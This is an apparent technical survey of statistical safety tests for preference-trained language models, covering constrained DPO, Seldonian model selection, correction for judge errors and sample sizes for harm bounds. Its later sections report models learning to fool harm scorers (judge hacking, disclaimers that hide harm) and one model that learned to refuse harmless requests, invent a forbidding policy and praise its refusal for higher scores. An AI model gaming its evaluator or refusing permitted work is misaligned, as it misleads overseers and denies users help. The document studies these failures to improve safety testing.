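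Constrained DPO, stepwise alignment and one-shot dualization start from Safe RLHF's goal of maximising reward under a limit τ on average cost. With a fixed weight λ on cost, the formula that DPO relies on gives the best model directly:

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(x,y)-\lambda C(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Constrained DPO uses a reward model and a cost model to relabel the comparisons by $R-\lambda C$, then trains on the new labels. For example, if one response has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and another has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, the first is preferred when λ is below 2/3 and the second when λ is above it. After training, the method estimates the model's average cost from the model's own responses, information that plain DPO lacks, and adjusts λ. However, each new λ requires another round of training.

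Stepwise alignment splits the exponential in two. Training on helpfulness alone gives a model $\pi_R\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(R/\beta)$, and the target is then

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_R(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{-C(x,y)}{\beta/\lambda}\Big)$$

This would be the target of DPO with $\pi_R$ as the reference model, $-C$ as the reward and $\beta/\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. So the developer runs DPO twice, first on helpfulness comparisons and then on harmlessness comparisons. Any shift $b(x)$ in the costs cancels within each comparison, and training needs no separate cost model. However, a meaningful limit on harm still requires a scorer with a fixed zero.

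One-shot dualization finds λ before any preference training. The right value minimises

$$D(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(x,y)-\lambda C(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\Big]\Big]+\lambda\tau,\qquad\lambda\ge 0$$

This formula uses only responses from the reference model, so the developer can sample and score them once, find λ, and then train once.

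In an invented example, 10% of the reference model's responses are harmful. Harmful responses have a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, harmless ones have zero for both, and β is 0.5. Maximising reward alone would raise the harm rate to 45%. For a limit of 1%, the best λ is about 2.2. To allow for the safety test's margin, the developer would use a stricter limit in the formula, such as 0.5%, which gives λ ≈ 2.5.

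This calculation assumes that training reaches $\pi_\lambda$ exactly, which real training won't do. The average inside the logarithm can also depend on rare responses when β is small. The chosen λ is a good starting point, but the developer should still measure harm on the selection prompts.

If $C$ is an ordinary cost score, all three methods have the safety compensation problem that Peng and colleagues describe. Using a yes-or-no judgment of harm instead would avoid it.

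### Preferences for helpfulness and labels for safety

Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, propose a method called PreSa that needs no comparisons of harm. Its data are preferences about reward and a safe-or-unsafe label for each example. An example in their work is a short stretch of behaviour in a control task, but the idea is easier to see with one prompt and one response. The preference part then becomes the DPO loss. The safety part first measures how much more $s_\theta$ has risen for a response than for the stored responses on average:

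$$u(x,y)=s_\theta(x,y)-\text{average of } s_\theta \text{ over the stored data}$$

It then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}}=w_s\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}\big[1-\sigma(u)\big]+w_u\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{unsafe}}\big[\sigma(u)\big]$$

PreSa treats safety as a constraint on preference learning and enforces it with an adjustable penalty, much as Safe RLHF does. Its safety objective makes safe responses more likely and unsafe ones less likely. The weights on safe and unsafe examples, $w_s$ and $w_u$, depend on the number of each, $n_s$ and $n_u$, through $\eta=w_sn_s/(w_un_u)$.

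Gong and colleagues report that PreSa beat existing methods on control tasks, including some with access to the true rewards and costs. That is weak evidence for language models. They dropped the reward and cost models because errors in them accumulate over many steps, and they accept that the usual two-stage approach works for language models. The constraint is also based on the probabilities of stored examples, so a limit on $\mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}}$ doesn't correspond to any particular harm rate. A developer can't set it to 1% and expect at most 1% of new answers to be harmful.

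The methods also differ in what a developer can do when the selection prompts predict a failure:

| Method | What it trains on | How to push harm down |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | Overall preferences | Change the data or settings and retrain |
| SafeDPO | Overall preferences and safety labels | Raise Δ and retrain |
| Constrained DPO | Comparisons relabelled by reward and cost models | Raise λ, relabel and retrain |
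| Stepwise alignment | Separate comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness | Raise λ and repeat only the harmlessness stage |
| One-shot dualization | Reward and cost scores, then one round of preference training | Lower τ, recompute λ from the same samples and retrain |
| PreSa | Preferences about reward and safety labels | Lower η to give unsafe examples more weight |

### Choosing one model from a family

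A developer can train several versions of a model and choose among them instead of repeatedly adjusting one. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach for agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners, such as warehouse robots from different suppliers. The method receives a fixed set of policies and does no training of its own. It uses logged data to compute a confidence bound on every constraint for each policy, and looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy all the constraints.

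Testing every language model in a family on the same safety set would multiply the risk. Similarly, *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) gives a limit of $k\delta$ for $k$ rounds of policy improvement. Choosing one model on the selection prompts and testing only that one keeps the risk at $\delta$.

The procedure below combines these parts and is not a published algorithm. Its inputs are prompts with comparisons, $K$ training settings, a harm limit $L$ and δ. $z$ is 1.645 for δ = 0.05, and $m$ is the number of safety prompts.

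```
 1  Split the prompts at random into T (training), V (selection), S (safety)
 2  For each setting k = 1, ..., K:
 3      Train model k with DPO or a variant, using only comparisons from T
 4      Generate one response from model k to each prompt in V
 5      p[k] = share of these responses that the scorer calls harmful
 6      r[k] = average helpfulness of these responses
 7      B[k] = p[k] + 2 * z * sqrt(p[k] * (1 - p[k]) / m)
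 8  Keep the models with B[k] <= L
 9  If none remain, return NSF
10  Candidate = the remaining model with the highest r[k]
11  Generate one response from the candidate to each of the m prompts in S
12  U = exact upper bound on the harm rate, with confidence 1 - delta
13  If U <= L, return the candidate; otherwise return NSF
```

Line 7 adapts the widened prediction from HC-RLHF and its predecessors to yes-or-no judgments. The guarantee depends only on lines 11 to 13 and on keeping S out of all earlier lines, so the developer can use a cheap scorer for V and human reviewers for S. The procedure is Seldonian when line 12 uses the exact bound.

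Suppose the limit is 1%, δ is 0.05, and V and S have 4,000 prompts each. A developer trains three models with different weights on harm and gets these invented results on V:

| Weight λ on harm | Harmful responses | $p_k$ | $B_k$ | Average helpfulness (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 0.80% | 1.26% | 7.4 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.50% | 0.87% | 7.1 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.20% | 0.43% | 6.2 |

The procedure chooses the model with λ = 1. As in the medical example, the model passes if it gives at most 29 harmful responses to the safety prompts. If its true harm rate is 0.5%, it passes about 98% of the time. The most helpful model would also be acceptable if its true harm rate were 0.8%, but it would then pass only about a third of the time.

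If every model is predicted to fail the safety test, line 9 ends the run before the safety set S is used. The developer can then change the training and start again with the same S.

### POSTPI and the reward that nobody observes

All the procedures so far need a scorer for new responses. POSTPI, short for Policy Optimization and Safety Test for Policy Improvement, needs only a preference dataset. For any initial policy $\pi_{\text{init}}$ and any δ that the user chooses, Tse and colleagues state its guarantee as

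$$\Pr\big(J(a(D))<J(\pi_{\text{init}})\big)\le\delta$$

Here $J$ is a policy's performance under the true reward. The 2015 algorithm of Thomas and colleagues compared performance with a number that the user chose, but preferences alone can't give such a number a fixed meaning. POSTPI avoids the problem by comparing the performance of two policies, just as a relative constraint compares their costs.

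Tse and colleagues give a theoretical analysis and report that POSTPI reliably provided the guarantee in Safety Gymnasium. Because the guarantee is relative to the initial policy, it doesn't rule out a harmful result if that policy was harmful.

Comparisons can support a claim about an unseen reward, as a simplified example shows, though this isn't POSTPI's own procedure. Suppose the true reward is $w$ times the amount of detail in a response, with $w$ unknown. In 100 independent comparisons between a response with one unit of detail and a response with none, people choose the detailed one 70 times. With 95% confidence, they would choose it at least 61.6% of the time in the long run, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that $w$ is at least 0.47. A new policy that gives more detail than the current one, and is otherwise the same, is then better for every $w$ in this range. An algorithm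 that accepts a new policy only if it is better for every $w$ in the range will accept a worse one at most 5% of the time.

The argument holds only if the assumed link between choices and rewards is correct, and researchers disagree about even the form of that link in tasks with many steps. One model assumes that people compare the rewards collected so far. The method PreSa builds on assumes that they compare regret, meaning how far each action fell short of the best available one. If two robots have collected no reward but one has moved closer to its goal, the reward model predicts a 50–50 choice, while the regret model predicts that people will prefer the one that moved closer.

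The data must also cover whatever the new policy changes. Suppose the new policy gives more detail but also invents more citations. If no comparison involved invented citations, the data place no limit on how bad those are, and a cautious algorithm would have to return NSF. A control task may have few enough relevant features for a dataset to cover them, but a language model's responses can change in many more ways, and large reward networks that fit the same comparisons can disagree widely about new text. This is the main obstacle to basing such a guarantee for a language model on stored preferences alone.

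A developer could use fresh comparisons, having people choose between the candidate's response and the initial model's on each of 1,000 held-out prompts, without allowing ties. At δ = 0.05, the candidate would pass a test of winning at least half the time if it won 527 or more. But a candidate can win more often than the initial model and still have a lower average reward. Suppose its reward is 1 point higher on 90% of prompts and 12 points lower on the rest. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it wins about 66% of comparisons, although its average reward is 0.3 points lower.

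Asking more people about each pair doesn't fully solve this. If a share $p$ of people would prefer the candidate's response, the reward gap is $\log(p/(1-p))$, and no estimate computed from a fixed number of yes-or-no answers has exactly that expected value for every $p$. So the safety test can't get an unbiased estimate of the reward gap from these answers, though it can use them to limit how often the candidate loses.

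## What does the test prove when a model scores the harm?

The safety test puts a limit on scores, so its guarantee covers harm only as far as the scores reflect it. If three clinicians read and score each answer, the guarantee is about what clinicians consider dangerous. HC-RLHF scores answers with a cost model instead, so its guarantee is about that network's outputs and would hold even if the network had learned to measure something other than harm, such as politeness.

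Scores can differ from the actual harm because every scorer makes mistakes. A developer can measure ordinary mistakes with human labels and adjust for them. But training can also teach a candidate model to give the harmful answers that the scorer misses, and error rates measured before training then no longer apply.

### How a scorer's mistakes change the certified rate

Suppose a scorer marks each response as harmful or harmless. Its sensitivity $s$ is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its false-alarm rate $f$ is the share of harmless responses that it flags. If a model's true harm rate is $p$, the scorer flags a share $q$ of all its responses:

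$$q=s\,p+f\,(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

If a scorer misses 30% of harmful responses and never raises a false alarm, then $s=0.7$ and $f=0$. If the safety test certifies that this scorer flags at most 1% of responses, the true harm rate may be as high as $0.01/0.7$, or about 1.4%. To certify a true rate of 1%, the developer would have to lower the limit on flagged responses to 0.7%.

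False alarms have the opposite effect. If the same scorer also flagged 0.3% of harmless responses, the two kinds of error would almost cancel at a true harm rate of 1%, but at a true rate of 3% the scorer would flag only 2.4% of responses. Since false alarms can only raise $q$, the true rate is at most $q/s$. A developer who knows only that the scorer catches at least 70% of harm can therefore ignore false alarms and divide the certified rate by 0.7 to get an upper limit on the true rate.

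A test that doesn't correct for the judge's false alarms is safe but can be impossible to pass, because harmless responses usually far outnumber harmful ones. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, compared a language-model judge with human judgments on 500 responses. The judge flagged 183 of 186 harmful responses, but also 43 of 314 harmless ones. At those error rates, it would flag about 14.5% of responses from a model whose true harm rate was 1%.

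### How often language-model judges are wrong

Several recent studies compared judges with human labels. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false negative rate of 9.6% on 270 responses, but that figure is the 26 missed harms divided by all 270 responses. The paper's other numbers imply that about 194 of the responses were harmful, so the judge missed about 13% of the harmful ones. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared a majority vote of judges with human labels on 2,869 responses.

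| Study | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *SARSteer* | 1.6% | 13.7% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | about 13% | about 13% |
| *Structured Visual Narratives*, harmful prompts | 18.3% | 10.0% |
| *Structured Visual Narratives*, benign prompts | 42.2% | 23.4% |

The last row matters most for a product whose users mainly ask ordinary questions. People marked 45 of the 1,435 responses to benign prompts as harmful, while the judges flagged 352. At the reported error rates, only about 26 of those 352 were harmful.

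Many papers instead report agreement, which can be high just because harm is rare. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), judges from two companies agreed on 95.2% of 250 responses. But one of them labeled only 21 responses unsafe, so a judge that labeled everything safe would have agreed with it 92% of the time. The two judges' Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.67. The study's main judge agreed more closely with a human annotator, with a κ of 0.86 on 185 responses.

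How researchers choose the responses used to check a judge also matters. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used one judge both to clean its training data and to measure its results. Two authors then labelled 100 responses the judge had classified as safe and 100 it had classified as unsafe, and their labels matched the judge's on 93%. Most of the roughly 14 errors were missed harms, so about eight or more of the 100 "safe" responses were harmful. If that share held for all responses the judge classified as safe, a model with no flagged responses could still have a harm rate of about 8%. The share would be lower for a safer model, because it produces less harm for the judge to miss.

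A judge's accuracy also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. A judge that does well on a public set of violent requests may therefore be a bad choice for a medical or financial service.

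Model judges do worst on responses to attacks, which are prompts written to break a model's safeguards. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on such responses. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four published safety judges did little better than chance. The sample was unusually hard. It contained only responses that another judge had already flagged, 78% of which turned out to be harmless, so it had few of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. It also can't show how much harm the first judge missed.

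### Correcting the bound with human labels

If people label some of the responses that the scorer has judged, the developer can estimate $s$ and $f$ and solve for $p$. Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language-model judges. In the paper's simulations, a 95% confidence interval computed from the judge's raw verdicts almost never contained the true value, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

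The corrected interval has to allow for errors in the estimates of $s$ and $f$ as well as for the limited number of responses. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, built this into a test that closely resembles the Seldonian safety test. It first converts the limit $L$ on true harm into a limit $q_L$ on flagged responses, then subtracts a margin:

$$q_L=f+(s-f)L$$

$$c=q_L-z\sqrt{\frac{q_L(1-q_L)}{n}+\frac{L^2s(1-s)}{n_1}+\frac{(1-L)^2f(1-f)}{n_0}}$$

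The model passes if the share of its responses that the scorer flags is below $c$. $n$ is the number of responses that only the scorer has judged, while $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of responses that people have labelled harmful and harmless. The three terms under the root account for random error in the flagged share, the estimate of $s$ and the estimate of $f$.

In an invented example, the limit is 1%, δ is 0.05 and the scorer judges 20,000 responses. In a separate labelled set, it flags 140 of 200 harmful responses and 10 of 2,000 harmless ones. Then $q_L$ is about 1.20% and $c$ is about 0.90%. A developer who treated the estimates of $s$ and $f$ as exact would use only the first term and get a threshold of 1.07%. A model with a true harm rate just above 1% would then pass about 24% of the time instead of 5%. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, which is estimated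 from only ten false alarms.

If 1% of a model's responses are harmful, people would have to read about 20,000 responses to find 200 harmful ones. A random sample of 2,000 would contain around 20. If the scorer caught 14 of those, its estimated sensitivity would again be 70%, but the 95% lower bound would be 49%. Dividing a certified 1% by 0.49 gives a true harm rate of up to about 2%.

Developers could collect harmful responses from other models or from more dangerous prompts, but the scorer's sensitivity may differ on those responses. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured $s-f$ for judges of exam answers. For one judge grading biology answers, it was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. The correction divides by this number, so using a value measured on a different model can be worse than not correcting the verdicts at all. In one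 of Fiedler's comparisons, doing so ranked the better model below the worse one, with high apparent confidence.

A developer might also do better by ignoring the scorer and using the human labels alone. Feng and colleagues derived a condition under which their test is more likely than one using only the human labels to pass a good model. For a limit of 1%, a true harm rate of 0.5% and a sensitivity of 90%, the condition requires a false-alarm rate below about 0.22%. Every judge in the table above has a much higher rate. A higher true harm rate makes the condition easier to meet, but raising the limit alone makes it harder. Feng and colleagues found a clear benefit from reliable judges in experiments with harm labels from the Safe RLHF project. Their guarantee relies on a normal approximation, so a Seldonian algorithm using it would be quasi-Seldonian. They warn that the approximation may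 be inaccurate for rare failures.

### When training has targeted the scorer

All these corrections assume that $s$ and $f$ stay the same between the labelled responses and the ones under test. Training against the scorer can break that assumption, as an invented example shows. A model answers 10% of prompts harmfully. Its scorer catches nine in ten of those answers and overlooks the rest, which come with a disclaimer. The developer trains the model to lower its score:

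| | Harmful answers the scorer catches | Harmful answers with a disclaimer | True harm rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9% | 1% | 10% | 90% |
| Training removes only what the scorer catches | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% | 33% |
| The model also learns to add disclaimers | 0.5% | 5% | 5.5% | 9% |

The scorer does not change, but its sensitivity drops sharply because training removes the harm it can detect. After training, the measured harm rate is 0.5% in both cases, and correcting it with the old sensitivity of 90% raises it to only 0.56%.

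New prompts don't help, because the scorer also overlooks disclaimers in the responses to them. A fully held-out test would need a different scorer as well as new prompts.

HC-RLHF has this weakness. Chittepu and colleagues used the same cost model to train the candidates, to run the safety test and to check the returned models on a large held-out dataset. The 30 runs without a failure therefore can't reveal harm that the cost model fails to detect. On 100 test prompts, the separate judge, a GPT-4 model from OpenAI, rated the HC-RLHF version of Llama less harmful than the model before preference training 85 times and more harmful 7 times. The improvement is therefore unlikely to exist only in the cost model's scores, but these comparisons don't show how often the final model is harmful.

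In reward over-optimisation, the score keeps rising as training continues while the quality it is supposed to measure stalls or falls. Mathematics is convenient for studying this problem because the true answers are known. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models to solve school-level problems, with a judge's approval as the only reward. A judge accepting a wrong answer corresponds to a harm-scoring model missing a harmful one. The judges accepted between 16% and 56% of wrong answers before training, and between 47% and 99% late in training. In the worst case, the judge accepted essentially all of the model's answers to held-out problems, though only 2% were correct. Larger judges from the same family were harder to fool, but all of them could be fooled.

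Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found the same pattern for general answer quality. They treated the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct and trained smaller judges to imitate it. They then trained language models to score well with these judges. On 1,000 held-out prompts, most of the language models eventually earned the top score from the judge used in their training, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Using a larger judge delayed the decline, but neither that nor a KL penalty prevented it.

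A judge's blind spot does no damage if the model never learns to exploit it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested a judge built to accept any answer that lacked the usual box around the final result. One model began to exploit this after about 300 such answers had earned a reward. Another produced only five in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit it. The study counts only the rise in wrongly accepted answers since the start of training, which helps separate exploitation from a judge's ordinary errors.

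DPO avoids part of the problem if the developer scores the model with an independent judge, because training never targeted that judge. However, a cost model trained on the same comparisons as the DPO model may share its mistakes. DPO can also over-optimise the comparisons. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, point out that DPO's loss can keep improving while the model's answers get worse. They train several models on separate parts of the data and favour responses to which all of them give high probability. This may produce better candidates, but the safety test still needs a way to identify harmful answers.

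### Why an accurate cost model is not enough

The cost model of Dai and colleagues matched nearly all the safety labels in its test set. But that accuracy is an average over responses that existing models had written, and a new model can produce more of the kind of response that the cost model gets wrong.

Lukas, summarising a 2025 paper written with Leon Lang, Joar Skalse and others, calls this "error-regret mismatch", where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one. The paper's central result is that if a bad policy's responses make up less than a share ε of the training data, a learned reward can have an average error of at most ε of the reward's range and still rate that policy as the best possible.

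The proof constructs a reward model that matches the true reward on every response except the bad policy's, which it gives the highest possible score. This model is wrong only on a share ε of the data, so its average error is small, yet no policy can score higher than the bad one. The post's example is a chatbot that answers dangerous questions with a cat emoji in place of every space. Hardly any training data look like that, so a reward model can be badly wrong about such answers and still have a small average error.

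A similar result holds with a KL penalty if the bad responses are rare enough in the data. A small enough average error would rule the problem out, but the required error shrinks with the probability of the rarest response, so it is too small to achieve for language models. These worst-case results prove that a harmful model can satisfy an accurate cost model, but they do not prove that ordinary training will produce such a model. This is still a serious gap in a safety test, which is supposed to work however the model was trained.

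### What each remedy restores

Developers have three main ways to close the gap:

| Remedy | What the guarantee then covers | Cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate scorer | The verdicts of a scorer that training didn't target | A second model, ideally built from different data | Both scorers overlook the same harms |
| Human labels on the whole safety set | Human verdicts | Thousands of new readings for each candidate | Reviewers disagree or miss subtle harm |
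| A scorer, with its errors measured again on the final candidate | Human verdicts | Fewer readings, if the scorer is good | A wide margin when harm is rare or false alarms are common |

The cheapest safeguard is to score the test with a different model from the one used in training. The developer must also keep this scorer out of decisions such as when to stop training, or the candidate will gradually adapt to it. Even a scorer that is new to the candidate can have the same weaknesses as the old one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which its judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong, so adding more judges doesn't guarantee a better verdict.

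When Liu and colleagues trained models against judges that reason before scoring, the models' scores rose with gpt-oss-120b as well as with those judges. One model had learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a policy that forbade them, and add a note praising its refusal. The same strategy led GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training, to prefer this model to a much stronger one about 90% of the time in a public comparison of creative writing. The small judges used in training had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, which helps explain the high scores it gave, but Liu and colleagues had no such link to explain GPT-4.1's preference.

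Changing only the style of a model's output can raise the share of harmful responses that a safety judge misses, by up to 24 percentage points in *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025). Preference training often changes a model's style, so it could have this effect even if the model never learns to exploit a particular judge.

Having people label the whole safety set removes the scorer, but human labels are imperfect too. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), three trained annotators agreed at a κ of 0.84, and the two safety experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reached only 0.69. A constraint can handle ordinary disagreement by defining harm as the majority verdict of a specified panel, as the medical example did, but this doesn't help when an answer misleads the whole panel.

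The third remedy lets the scorer judge a large number of the candidate's responses, while people label a smaller random sample from the same candidate. For each labelled response, let $h$ be the human verdict and $j$ the scorer's, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The estimate is

$$\hat p=\text{share flagged in the large sample}+\text{average of }(h-j)\text{ in the labelled sample}$$

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. The estimate's expected value is the true harm rate however inaccurate the scorer is, as the safety test's proof requires. The method doesn't assume that the scorer makes the same errors on the candidate as on other models. If the candidate has learned in training to produce harmful outputs that the scorer rates as harmless, the average difference between the human labels and the scorer's scores will be large.

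The scorer reduces the margin only if its labels differ from people's labels less often than harm occurs. Suppose the true harm rate is 0.5%, the scorer labels 20,000 responses and people label 2,000 others. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, the 95% margin is about 0.21 percentage points, compared with 0.26 from the human labels alone. Matching that margin without the scorer would take about 1,200 more human labels. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the margin grows to about 0.85 points, and the developer would do better without the scorer. A refined version of the method avoids most of that increase by giving the scorer less weight when it is unreliable.

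A judge with the error rates in the studies above would save little or no human work in testing the medical service's 1% limit on dangerous advice. It would be more useful for a model with a true harm rate of around 20%, because harm would be common enough to outweigh false alarms. In either case, the developer should choose the judge and its settings before looking at the labels. Feng and colleagues warn that choosing a judge using the same labels that measure its errors makes wrongful passes more likely.

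## How many held-out prompts does the test need, and can they be reused?

To show with 95% confidence that a model's harm rate is at most 1%, a developer needs at least 299 held-out prompts, and 299 are enough only if the model answers all of them harmlessly. A limit of 0.1% takes 2,995 prompts, and a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million. These figures are for one test of one model. If the model fails and the developer tries another on the same prompts, the risk of accepting an unsafe model rises above 5%. The guarantee no longer holds at all if the developer studied the failures before trying the next model.

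### Sample sizes for a clean record

If a model's harm rate is exactly $L$, the chance that it gives no harmful response to $m$ random prompts is $(1-L)^m$. The test can accept a clean record only if this chance is at most δ, which gives

$$m\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-L)}\approx\frac{3}{L}\quad\text{for }\delta=0.05$$

With Hoeffding's inequality, the margin by itself has to fit under the limit, so $m$ must be at least $\ln(1/\delta)/(2L^2)$.

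| Limit on the harm rate | Prompts needed, exact bound | Prompts needed, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 600 |
| 1% | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 1.5 trillion |

Making the limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many prompts with the exact bound and a hundred times as many with Hoeffding's.

Three million prompts are too many for human reviewers. The medical service needs six minutes of clinicians' time per answer, so reviewing three million answers would take 300,000 hours. A language-model judge could read them all, but if it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 100,000, it would produce about 30 false alarms, and the model being tested would fail unless people checked and overruled them.

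*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the exact bound to repeated responses to one fixed prompt. It computes both a lower and an upper limit and splits the allowed error δ equally between them, which would raise the 299 in the table to 368. A safety test needs only the upper limit, so it can use all of δ there.

An algorithm can also get a lower limit on the probability of harm by searching the tree of possible responses for harmful ones and adding up their probabilities. The true probability can't be less than this sum, so the search can expose a danger too rare for random sampling to find. It can't show that a model is safe, because it may miss other harmful responses.

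### The exact bound when some responses are harmful

The exact bound for yes-or-no results is also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, after the statisticians who published it in 1934. If $k$ of $m$ responses are harmful, the upper bound $U$ is the harm rate at which $k$ or fewer harmful responses would have a chance of exactly δ:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{m}{i}U^i(1-U)^{m-i}=\delta$$

A developer can avoid solving this equation by using an equivalent rule from *Available Guardrails*. The tested model passes if a model exactly at the limit would have at most a δ chance of giving as few harmful responses or fewer. With 1,000 prompts and a limit of 1%, a model at the limit gives four or fewer harmful responses 2.9% of the time and five or fewer 6.6% of the time. At δ = 0.05, the test therefore allows at most four harmful responses.

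Allowing one harmful response under the 1% limit takes 473 prompts. Two take 628, three take 773 and four take 913.

### Why the t-test fails for rare harms

With no harmful responses the t bound has no margin, as in the earlier example with 200 prompts, so it puts the harm rate at zero whether the developer tested three prompts or three thousand. A small number of harmful responses causes a milder version of the same error, because the sample then tends to understate the true variation. These are the chances that a model just above a 1% limit passes at δ = 0.05:

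| Safety prompts | t bound | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 0% |
| 299 | 20% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 3% |
| 4,000 | 6% | 4% |

With 100 prompts, no model can pass under the exact bound. With 299, a model that gives one harmful response passes under the t bound but not under the exact bound. Even 4,000 prompts are too few for the t bound if the limit is strict. At a limit of 0.1%, a model whose true rate of harmful responses is just above the limit passes about 9% of the time.

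Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same fault in ordinary benchmark error bars based on the central limit theorem (CLT). On a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, some of the normal-approximation intervals had zero width. In simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, averaged over all possible accuracies. The approximation is worst near 0% and 100%, and harm rates should be near 0%.

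Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval because the exact bound is often wider than it needs to be. This is sensible advice for measuring accuracy, but it is less suitable for a safety test. A one-sided Wilson bound would pass a model under a 1% limit after 268 prompts without a failure, but a model just above the limit has a 6.8% chance of producing that result, so an algorithm using this bound would be only quasi-Seldonian.

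### Tighter bounds for graded scores

The exact bound works only for yes-or-no judgments. Hoeffding's inequality is valid for scores with a known range, but it requires more prompts than necessary when the variance is low. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) points out that the inequality allows for a variance of 1/4 for scores between 0 and 1. Yes-or-no harm at a rate of 1% has a variance of only about 0.01.

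Empirical Bernstein bounds use the variance in the sample instead, plus a term that guards against a misleadingly small one. A common version, by Maurer and Pontil, is

$$U_{EB}=\bar g+s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}+\frac{7(b-a)\ln(2/\delta)}{3(m-1)}$$

With 4,000 prompts and costs clipped to between −10 and 10 with a standard deviation of 3, the margin is 0.17, compared with 0.39 for Hoeffding's bound and 0.08 for the t bound. The last term keeps the margin above zero even when every cost in the sample is the same.

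*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) uses the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which works for any scores between 0 and 1. If all the scores are zero, it needs 299 prompts for a 1% limit, the same as the exact bound. With 1,000 yes-or-no results, it allows three harmful responses, while the exact bound allows four.

Betting bounds, the subject of *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020), come from an imaginary gambler who bets against the claim that the model is unsafe. The gambler gains money on each harmless response and loses money on each harmful one. If the model is unsafe, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20. The model therefore passes at δ = 0.05 if the gambler reaches that point.

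For a 1% limit, a gambler who always stakes the maximum needs 299 harmless responses for the model to pass, but loses everything on the first harmful one. Staking half the maximum takes 595 harmless responses, and each harmful response adds about 138 to that number. With this test, the developer can check after every response and stop as soon as the model passes, which saves work when people do the scoring.

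The other bounds aren't valid if a developer adds prompts after seeing the results. Suppose a developer tests 299 prompts with the exact bound, finds one harmful response, and adds 174 prompts to reach the 473 needed to pass with one harmful response. A model just above the limit now has two opportunities to pass, which raises its total chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

### How likely a good model is to pass

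A clean record on 299 prompts is the least evidence that can satisfy a 1% limit, and many acceptable models won't produce one. If the test allows $k$ harmful responses and the model's true harm rate is $r$, its chance of passing is

$$\Pr(\text{pass})=\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{m}{i}r^i(1-r)^{m-i}$$

For a limit of 1% and δ = 0.05, this gives:

| Safety prompts | Harmful responses allowed | True rate 0.2% | True rate 0.5% | True rate 0.8% |
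|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 55% | 22% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 95% | 44% | 10% |
| 4,000 | 29 | over 99% | 98% | 34% |
| 10,000 | 83 | over 99% | over 99% | 66% |

With 1,000 prompts, a model that causes half the permitted harm fails the test more often than it passes. It needs roughly 2,000 prompts for about an 80% chance of passing.

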